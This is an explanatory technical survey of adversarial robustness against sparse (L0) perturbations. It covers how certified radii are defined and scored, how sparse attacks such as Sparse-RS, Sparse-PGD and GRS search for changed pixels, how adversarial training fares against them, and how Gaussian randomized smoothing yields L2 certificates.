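# Certifying classifiers against sparse (L0) adversarial perturbations, and why L2 smoothing does not carry over

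## What is a sparse attack, and what does a certificate against it promise?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. An attacker can usually take an input that such a network classifies correctly and alter it slightly so that the network gets it wrong, often in a way that a person would not notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

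A sparse attack changes only a few of the numbers that make up the input, such as a few pixels of an image, but can set them to any value. Changing a single pixel is enough to fool some networks. Certification means trying to prove that no attack of a stated size can change the classifier's answer on a given input. The leading way to certify large networks, smoothing with Gaussian noise, gives proofs that cover changes up to a certain Euclidean (straight-line) length. These proofs are weak against an attacker who changes a few numbers by large amounts, and since 2019 researchers have built other methods for that case.

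### Four ways to measure a change

Take an input of four numbers between 0 and 1, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). One attacker turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.0), which differs from x by (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4). A second attacker adds 0.1 to every number. Which change is larger depends on the distance:

| Distance | What it measures | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates that differ | 2 | 4 |
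| L1 | sum of the absolute differences | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | largest single difference | 0.4 | 0.1 |

By three of the measures the second change is the smaller one. By L0 it is twice the size of the first, and as large as a change to this input can be. (Many papers write ℓ0 for L0, and some call it the Hamming distance.)

An attacker can concentrate an L2 budget on a few pixels or spread it over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give an example in which pixel values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An L2 distance of 1 could then change one pixel by 255 in the original units, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. An L0 budget of ten pixels lets the attacker change up to ten pixels by any amount, from one brightness level to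 all 255.

### What the attacker may do

Let the input x have d coordinates, where coordinate i can take values from a_i to b_i, and let r be the attacker's budget. The attacker may replace x by any member of the set

$$B_0^r(x)=\{x' : a_i \le x'_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i,\ \text{and } x'_i \ne x_i \text{ for at most } r \text{ values of } i\}.$$

This set is the L0 ball of radius r around x. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels some point in the ball differently from x. The attacker is free to choose which coordinates to change, and the defender does not know the choice. Unless a paper states otherwise, the attacker changes the input at test time and does not alter the training data.

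For colour images, the definition does not specify whether a coordinate is a pixel or a channel value. Each pixel has three channel values, for red, green and blue, so a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 channel values. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count pixels, so a changed pixel counts once however many of its channels differ. Other authors count channel values. A guarantee for r pixels also covers any change to r channel values, since those values lie in at most r pixels, but a guarantee for r channel values covers only r/3 whole pixels, rounded down. Comparing results that use different units can therefore mislead. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Levine and Feizi compare their own typical result of 16 with a competing method's 1, and point out that the 1 refers to a single channel of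 a single pixel.

The range of values an attacker can use also matters. Pixel values are limited, and a classifier can first clip anything outside [0, 1] back into that interval. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, therefore assume without loss of generality that the attacker stays inside it. A bank transfer or a sensor reading may have no such limit, so changing one entry can make the L2 distance arbitrarily large while the L0 distance is only 1. Proofs that only count changed coordinates still apply in that case, but proofs that compute bounds on a network's output need finite input ranges.

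Sparse attacks include some more structured attacks, such as patch attacks, in which a printed sticker covers part of the scene. A patch changes a block of neighbouring pixels, so a guarantee for any r pixels also holds for patches of up to r pixels. Even a small patch of five by five pixels requires r to be at least 25.

### Tables, words and graphs

Counting changed coordinates makes sense for some data where adding up the sizes of the changes does not. In a table that lists a person's age, income and occupation, an L2 distance would add years to dollars, and it has no natural value for the step from "nurse" to "teacher". For this reason, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) argue in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* that L0 analysis suits tables whose columns have different types or scales. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026)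 likewise finds that the similarity measures used to limit changes to images do not transfer to tables. Hammoudeh and Lowd also give the example of a sensor network in which each column comes from a different device. The L0 budget is then the number of devices an attacker has taken over, because an attacker with r devices controls r columns completely and no others.

The threat model lets the attacker create implausible records, such as a five-year-old surgeon. This makes a guarantee harder to obtain but no less valid, because a proof that covers every possible value of a column also covers the plausible ones.

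In text, the coordinates are word positions. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) allows any word at each changed position, where some earlier work allowed only words from a list of synonyms, and sets the budget as a share of the text's length. Scaling the budget this way makes sense because four words can be most of a short sentence. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), which measures L0 distance as the number of substituted words, tested guarantees on samples of 200 inputs. For the language model BERT, only 6.42% of inputs were provably safe against every four-word substitution on short sentence pairs, while 61.52% were provably safe against every three-word substitution on long film reviews.

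Graphs fit the model most directly. A graph with n nodes is an n × n grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever an edge joins two nodes, so adding or deleting an edge flips one entry. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of a classifier that detects fake news from a social network, whose opponents have reason to create or remove links. They set separate budgets for added and deleted edges, and recover the ordinary L0 ball of radius r by covering every way to split r between the two. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) also caps the changes at each node. Bojchevski and colleagues have no such cap, which gives the attacker more power. For data made of zeros and ones, the L1 size of a change equals its L0 size, the L2 size is the square root of that, and the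 L-infinity size is 1 for any change. If a coordinate can change by more or less than 1, L0 no longer determines L1 and L2.

### The shape of the L0 ball

Consider an input with three coordinates, drawn as a point at the centre of a cube. With a budget of one, the attacker can move it along any one of the three axes, so the L0 ball is three line segments that cross at the input. With a budget of two, the ball is three flat sheets that cross there. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) illustrates this case for several positions of the input. For d coordinates and a budget of r, the ball is a union of $\binom{d}{r}$ flat slices, one for each choice of r coordinates. Each slice has r dimensions, or 3r if the coordinates are colour pixels.

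Such a set is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can leave it. If x = (0, 0, 0) and r = 1, then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both allowed, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0) is not, because it changes two coordinates. The balls of the other three distances are convex, and many of the standard methods for analysing networks rely on convexity.

The slices are thin, but each one extends to the edge of the input domain. As Pal and colleagues observe, setting any one pixel to 1 already puts an image on the boundary of [0, 1]^d. A small L2 ball around an input in the middle of the domain stays well away from that boundary. An earlier theory of L2 robustness by some of the same researchers relied on this, so its proofs do not extend to the sparse case. Because the slices are so long, the smallest box that contains the L0 ball is the entire domain. Many verification tools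 can check whether a classifier's answer stays constant throughout a box, but a classifier whose answer is constant over the entire domain is useless. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work out the smallest convex set that contains the ball, which is much tighter than the box.

Checking the slices one by one takes too long for all but the smallest budgets. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from the MNIST test collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of ways to choose five of them at about 2.4 × 10^12. A program that settled a million choices a second would need four weeks for one image. Each choice also covers about 10^12 different images at the usual 256 brightness levels. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the number of five-pixel sets exceeds 10^21. Every certification method must therefore reach a conclusion about all of these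 cases without checking each one.

### Certificates and how to score them

A certificate is a proof that a classifier assigns the same class to every member of $B_0^r(x)$ as it does to x. The certified radius R(x) is the largest r for which a method can prove this. The radius is specific to each input, so a clear picture of a "1" may have a large radius while a smudged "4" has a radius of zero.

A certificate does not establish that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every image a cat is perfectly robust. The usual score therefore asks for both properties at once. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least r:

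$$\text{CertAcc}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R(x_i)\ge r],$$

where f is the classifier, y_i is the true class of test input x_i, N is the number of test inputs, and each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The score can only fall as r grows. Papers often compress the curve into one number, the median certified radius, which is the largest r at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

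Levine and Feizi illustrate the rule with five images. The classifier gets two wrong, and the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 60% at r = 1 and 40% at r = 2, so the median certified radius is 1. The median over only the three correctly classified images would be 2.

The median certified radius counts errors against a classifier, so when accuracy is near one half it can be low even if the correctly classified images have large radii. One of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifiers was right on 52.75% of images and had a median certified radius of 0, but the median among the images it classified correctly was 63 pixels. Another was right on 61% and had a median of 16, or 33 among the correct ones. The second classifier ranks far higher by overall median, even though the first has larger guarantees on the images it gets right. Showing this difference takes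 the full curve of certified accuracy against radius.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An easier way to assess a classifier is to attack it and record how often it still classifies correctly. Cohen and colleagues call defences that rest on such evidence empirical, and note that stronger attacks later broke many of them. The result depends heavily on which attack is used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports on a network trained specifically to resist sparse changes to small colour images. With a budget of 20 pixels, one established attack left 84.0% of the test images correctly classified, while the paper's own attack left 58.0%. Anyone who had run only the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 26 percentage points, with no way to tell from that result.

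Attacks thus give an upper bound on robustness, while certificates give a lower bound. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 pixels for one classifier, and the attack they tried needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat it, so the true median lies somewhere between. Such a gap may come partly from a weak attack and partly from a loose proof. Exact certification methods always determine whether a successful attack exists. Conservative methods may fail to produce a proof even when no successful attack exists, so an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses a conservative method because its film reviews have a median of 10^31 possible variants, too many to enumerate.

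Bojchevski and colleagues describe certificates as "by definition unbreakable", unlike defences that a future attacker may defeat. This holds only within the stated budget, so a certificate for five changed pixels gives no assurance about six.

Many certificates also carry a small chance of error. Smoothing methods run a model on many randomized copies of an input and return the most frequent answer. Their proofs depend on the probability of that answer, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit from a finite sample. The resulting certificate holds with confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which the smoothed classifier is not robust. This error comes from the certifier's random sampling. If the estimated limit is correct, the guarantee covers every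 attack within the budget.

A deterministic certificate has no such α. The method of Deng and colleagues either proves that the classifier's answer is the same on the whole L0 ball or returns an image that changes it, provided that its solver is sound and the computation finishes. A deterministic guarantee is logically stronger, and Hammoudeh and Lowd count determinism among the advantages of their method. The difference can have little effect on the size of the certified radius, though. Levine and Feizi first worked at 95% confidence with 10,000 random copies per image. When they repeated the certification on MNIST and ImageNet at 99.9% confidence, using 100,000 copies and therefore ten times as many runs of the network, the median radii did not change.

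## How are sparse attacks found, and how far do defences without certificates get?

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's loss, a measure of its error, rises as each input coordinate increases. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it has left it, and repeats. PGD works badly with an L0 budget, so sparse attacks combine the gradient with some form of search, or do without the gradient. Defences without certificates depend on these attacks, which researchers use both to train networks and to test them.

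### Why the gradient is not enough

The number of changed coordinates stays the same when an already changed coordinate shifts slightly further, and rises by one when an unchanged coordinate shifts at all. Its derivative is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, so an attacker cannot use it to reduce the count. A gradient step also alters nearly every pixel, so the attacker must undo all but r of the changes to get back within the budget, and the remaining changes can point in quite a different direction from the gradient. Zhong and Liu (2024) explain in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD0, an attack that works this way, is very likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

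Large changes cause a further problem, because the gradient only describes small ones. Define the margin as the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that an attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Suppose the attacker changes pixel i by v, a list of C numbers, one for each colour channel. With g_i for the margin's gradient at that pixel, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the bound

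$$|\Delta M-\langle g_i,v\rangle|\le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\lVert v\rVert_2^2\le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i C,$$

where ΔM is the true change in the margin, ⟨g_i, v⟩ is the change that the gradient predicts, and λ_i measures how fast the gradient itself varies as the pixel changes. For a tiny step the error is negligible. A sparse attacker can move a pixel across its whole range, and the error can then exceed the prediction. The same paper measured this partway through attacks on two ImageNet networks. Changing the pixels in the top 0.1% by predicted effect should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

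A sparse attacker must choose which pixels to change and what to change them to. Many attacks write the change as a product, δ = m ⊙ v, where v holds a proposed change for every pixel and the mask m is one at the pixels the attacker changes and zero elsewhere. The values in v can vary continuously, much as in an L-infinity attack, but the mask must be chosen from the $\binom{d}{r}$ ways to pick r of the d pixels.

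### Ways to search

One family of attacks picks pixels greedily. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack rates each input value by how strongly it influences the class scores, changes the most influential values, and recomputes the ratings. GreedyPixel, a more recent attack, ranks the pixels once, using the gradient at the unaltered image, and keeps that order throughout.

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner first finds a successful L2 attack, which usually alters many pixels. It then restores the pixel that seems to contribute least, judged by the product of its gradient and its change, and attacks again using only the remaining pixels. It repeats these steps until no attack with the remaining pixels succeeds.

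The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search that needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidates, each a position and a colour, combines them into new candidates and retains the better ones. A 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 positions with 16.8 million possible colours each, so there are about 17 billion candidates even for a single pixel.

Sparse-RS, a random search, reduces the number of candidates by setting every channel of a changed pixel to its lowest or highest value, which leaves eight colours per pixel and 8,192 candidates for a one-pixel attack. It starts with r random pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them for others, and keeps a swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified model to show how much this last rule matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20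 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. An attacker who picks pixels blindly and accepts every pick succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one who swaps a single pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

Sparse-PGD, the attack of Zhong and Liu, makes the choice of pixels continuous by giving each pixel a score. The mask selects the r pixels with the highest scores. In every round, the attack uses the gradient to update both the scores and the proposed pixel values. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack redraws the scores at random. The projected version of the attack updates only the values of pixels currently in the mask, while the unprojected version updates the values of all pixels, so that a pixel already has a useful value when it enters the mask.

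Another approach replaces the count of changes with a smooth function. σ-zero, published in 2025, is the best-known attack of this type. Liu, Li and Chen (2024) write out one such function for attacks on time series in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

With τ = 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.96 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.01. The attack adds this sum to its objective as a penalty, which pushes small changes towards zero. The result is often only nearly sparse, and Liu and colleagues treat any change below 10⁻⁶ as zero. L0 distance counts each of these tiny changes in full, so an attacker has to set them to exactly zero before the attack fits a sparse budget.

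### How strong are the newest attacks?

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. Since no single method was best on every network, Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

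An attack from November 2026, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), puts the gradient inside a random search. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, but the gradient guides what it proposes:

- It draws new pixels at random with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly, since the very top of that ranking is often wrong.
- It ranks the pixels already changed by how much each contributes, and restores the weakest with a stronger preference, because this ranking is often more reliable.
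- It sets each channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum according to the sign of the gradient.
- It does not propose the same pixel twice until it has accepted a swap.

The table gives results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. All budgets are measured in pixels.

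| Network and training | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 (Rebuffi) | 20 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
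| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained for L-infinity (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

An ordinary ImageNet network fails on nearly every image when an attacker changes 50 of the image's 50,176 pixels (0.1%). Across 18 such settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight, and in 17 it was either better or within one percentage point. GRS needs the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes through the network per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble.

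Most of GRS's strength comes from its rule for accepting swaps. When the researchers changed GRS to accept every proposal, robust accuracy rose by 9 to 29 percentage points, which means the attack became far weaker. On the networks trained on sparse attacks, the gradient's rankings correlate negatively with the true effects of single changes. GRS still beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one of those networks, for reasons that remain unexplained.

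The older attacks were much weaker on CIFAR-10. On nine robust networks with 20 changed pixels, GreedyPixel left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified, PGD0 left 15% to 30%, and σ-zero left 19% to 37%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero because it minimizes the number of changed channel values, while the test counts changed pixels. On two robust ImageNet networks with 50 changed pixels, σ-zero was about as strong as GRS.

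### Cleaning and detecting attacked inputs

Sparse changes often look like specks of noise, so one defence is to remove them before classification. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the nine values in the square centred on it, which removes a lone white pixel from a dark region. But an attacker who knows about the filter can set that median to any value by changing five of the nine pixels. Truncation, a related method that discards the most extreme terms of a sum, has theoretical guarantees for some simple kinds of data.

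Tests of a cleaning defence therefore have to use an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, for example by treating the filter and the network as a single classifier. A filter may block useful gradients (gradient masking), but Sparse-RS still works because it uses only the classifier's outputs. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences, several of which transformed or cleaned the input. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adapted attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. These tests used L2 and L-infinity budgets, so they don't measure how often sparse attacks succeed, but a filter against sparse changes needs the same kind of test.

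Detection methods try to flag attacks without changing the input. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely features from inside the classifier spread and how they respond to small amounts of Gaussian noise. To set the alarm threshold, it pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and records how large a difference arises by chance. With batches of ten images, it detected attacks almost every time at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

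The threshold limits false alarms on clean data but not missed attacks, so even a detector with a proven false-alarm rate gives no certificate. An alarm applies to the whole batch without identifying the attacked image, and a harmless shift in the incoming data can trigger it. Zhou and colleagues emphasize L2 and L-infinity attacks, and one of their two statistics relies on the observation that small changes leave an image close to the boundary between classes. That reasoning may not apply to sparse attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. They describe an earlier detector based on diffusion models (networks that generate images by removing noise) as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

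### Training for other distances

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training data. For network weights θ, loss L and training examples (x_i, y_i), it aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i}\ L(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

where each change δ_i must stay within a budget. In practice an attack supplies an approximate maximum, and the training step then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

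Zhong and Liu tested how networks trained with different budgets withstand sparse attacks. Their results for CIFAR-10, with 20 changed pixels and sparse-AutoAttack as the attack, are:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, budget 8/255 (four networks) | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2, budget 0.5 (four networks) | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
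| L1, budget 12 (two networks) | 76.2% to 80.7% | 16.8% to 16.9% |
| Sparse, using PGD0 (two networks) | 77.5% to 90.0% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
| Sparse, using Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse, using Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The training budgets explain much of the pattern. Turning one black pixel white is a change of L2 size √3, or about 1.73, which is more than three times the L2 training budget of 0.5. L-infinity training never changes a channel value by more than 8/255. Neither kind of training includes pixel changes as large as those a sparse attacker uses. L1 training with a budget of 12 allows four black pixels to be turned white, and the resulting networks do better, though they still fail on more than four images in five.

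An L1 attack can also make small changes to many values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by limiting how far any one channel value could move during an L1 attack. With limits of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success against ordinary networks. Much of L1 training may therefore go toward resisting diffuse changes, which have little in common with a sparse attack.

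### Training on sparse attacks

The two networks trained with PGD0 show that training against a weak attack can make a network resistant to that attack without making it robust to sparse changes in general. One of them classified 61.1% of images correctly under PGD0 but only 4.5% under the ensemble.

Sparse-PGD finds stronger attacks in few steps, which makes it more useful for training. Zhong and Liu ran it for 20 steps on each batch of training images, and let it change more pixels in training than in testing, 120 versus 20 on CIFAR-10. Their sAT method trains on the attacked images alone. sTRADES combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and it improved accuracy both with and without an attack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT raised robust accuracy at 200 pixels from 0.0% to 61.2%. On German traffic signs, it raised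 robust accuracy at 600 pixels from 0.3% to 85.4%.

Training with twenty attack steps per batch is slow. On one graphics processor, sAT took about five hours on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours on ImageNet-100. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step instead in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

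With sAT, the cause was catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the quick attack used in training but no stronger one. The one-step attack made images easier for the one-step sAT network, which classified 90.4% of the altered images correctly but only 77.5% of clean ones. In L2 and L-infinity training, the same failure comes from changes of the wrong size, and shrinking them produces attacks that succeed. With sAT, accuracy stayed at or above 69% when the changes were scaled down to between a tenth and four fifths of their size. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, so remedies that adjust the size of the changes cannot correct the problem.

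Zhong and colleagues also found that sparse training has an unusually rough loss. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst attacks on the same image under each. If G(θ) is the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the weights, their bound is

$$\lVert G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_2)\rVert\le L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+L_{\theta x}\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert+4L_\theta,$$

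where the three constants L describe how smoothly the network responds to its weights and inputs. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the first term vanishes but the others need not. A tiny update to the weights can shift the worst attack to an entirely different set of pixels, which makes δ₁ − δ₂ large. With 120 pixels, or 360 channel values, its L2 length can reach √720, or about 27. For an L2 budget of 0.5 it cannot exceed 1. In experiments, the loss was more sharply curved for a sparse budget of one pixel than for the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets.

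Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities, for example a running average of the network's earlier predictions. A trade-off loss gives weight w to the attacked image and 1 − w to the clean one, which multiplies the term containing δ₁ − δ₂ by w. For one-step sAT, the trade-off loss alone reached 2.6% and overfitted, while soft labels alone reached 29.3%. The best combination used one-step sTRADES, which already includes a trade-off loss, with soft labels and random noise on the training images. It reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training, while 20-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% in more than five hours. On ImageNet-100, the one-step method took 44 hours.

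### What a successful attack proves

Let R*(x) be the true robust radius of an input, the largest budget at which no sparse attack whatsoever changes the classifier's answer. If an attack changes the answer by altering s coordinates, then R*(x) is at most s − 1. Anyone can check this by counting the changed coordinates and running the classifier once on the altered input. Together with a certified radius R(x), it gives

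$$R(x)\le R^*(x)\le s-1.$$

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and it can only fall as people try more attacks, because a failed attack leaves it unchanged. For the sTRADES network at 20 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack gave 61.3% on 2,000 test images and GRS gave 58.0%, while a longer run of an earlier version of GRS gave 55.3%.

Zhong and Liu report patch attacks that lower the limit again. Two patches of 3 × 3 pixels contain at most 18 pixels, so any attack confined to them is also a valid 20-pixel attack. Under such attacks, the sTRADES network classified 46.7% of images correctly, compared with 61.7% under the ensemble's search over scattered pixels. The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100. Two 10 × 10 patches stay within the 200-pixel budget and reduced the sAT network's robust accuracy to 10.0%, compared with 61.2% for scattered pixels.

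Zhong and Liu attribute these drops to a kind of attack that the networks were not trained against. The patches fit inside the original budgets, so the drops also show that the search over scattered pixels had missed many successful attacks. A likely reason is that scattered pixels give a far larger search space. A 224 × 224 image has about 10⁵⁶⁵ sets of 200 pixels, but only about 10⁹ pairs of positions for two 10 × 10 patches. The true robust accuracy of that network at 200 pixels is at most 10%, and no attack can establish how much lower it is.

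## How does Gaussian smoothing certify robustness in L2 distance?

Gaussian smoothing gives a proof of robustness without any analysis of the network's weights. The proof relies on the known distribution of the noise, which limits how fast the vote over noisy copies can change as the input moves. Lecuyer and colleagues first used this idea as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues improved the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues then derived the largest radius that this kind of argument can certify.

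### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns classes to inputs. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when normal noise of standard deviation σ is added independently to every coordinate:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let p be the probability of the winning class. The certificate depends only on σ and p, so the method is useful only when p is high, which usually requires training f on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, smoothing reached 63.4% certified accuracy at radius zero with noise in training and 8.4% without it.

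### The worst base classifier

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the input. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ, and A is certain to win if f still returns it with probability above one half. The certifier knows p but knows nothing else about f. The safe course is to assume the worst classifier that fits this knowledge, which Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, write as a minimum over all classifiers h with the same p:

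$$\rho(p)=\min_{h:\ \Pr[h(x+\varepsilon)=A]=p}\ \Pr[h(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A].$$

The real f is one of the candidates, so its probability of returning A at x + δ is at least ρ(p).

Each candidate labels some region of the input space A, and noise centred on x lands in that region with probability p. The worst candidate chooses the region so that noise centred on x + δ lands there as rarely as possible. How much a point z contributes to the second probability, relative to the first, is the ratio of the two noise densities:

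$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that the worst region S consists of the points with the lowest ratios, up to some cutoff t. Swapping part of S for an outside part with the same probability s under the original noise cannot lower the region's probability under the shifted noise. Removing the old part lowers that probability by at most ts, because its ratios are at most t, while adding the new part raises it by more than ts, because its ratios are above t.

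The ratio rises with δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. S is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For S to have probability p, its boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards that boundary, which leaves

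$$\rho(p)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which is positive whenever p exceeds one half.

The result depends only on the L2 length of δ, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. Changing the direction of δ rotates the worst-case half-space but leaves the calculation the same. A large change to one coordinate therefore counts as much as a small change to every coordinate if both have the same L2 length.

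If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. An attack of length 1 shifts the noise by two standard deviations, so the probability of A stays at or above Φ(2.326 − 2), or 63%. Raising p to 0.999 extends the radius only to 1.55.

With more than two classes, A can be the most likely class with probability below 1/2. If the runner-up has probability p_B, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which equals the simpler formula when p_B = 1 − p.

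### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is tight. For any δ longer than R, the half-space classifier above has the observed probability p at x, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at x + δ. The class probabilities at x are not enough to rule out that classifier, so no larger radius holds for every base classifier. The changes that the certifier can prove harmless therefore form exactly an L2 ball of radius R.

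A particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Consider a one-dimensional f that returns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else, with σ = 1. Noise centred on 0 lands in the middle interval 46% of the time, and noise centred anywhere else lands there less often. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 for every input, so no attack can change its output. But p is only 0.54 at 0, so the certified radius there is 0.1. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A two-class linear classifier has no gap, because each class region is a half-space and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

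### Estimating the probability

Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Turn the count k into a lower limit for p with the Clopper-Pearson method. The limit is the point above which a count of k or more would have a probability greater than α, here 0.001.
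4. If the lower limit exceeds one half, return the class and the radius that the limit gives. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class that won the first vote partly by luck has an inflated share of that vote. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class's true probability is at most one half, so the procedure abstains with probability at least 99.9%.

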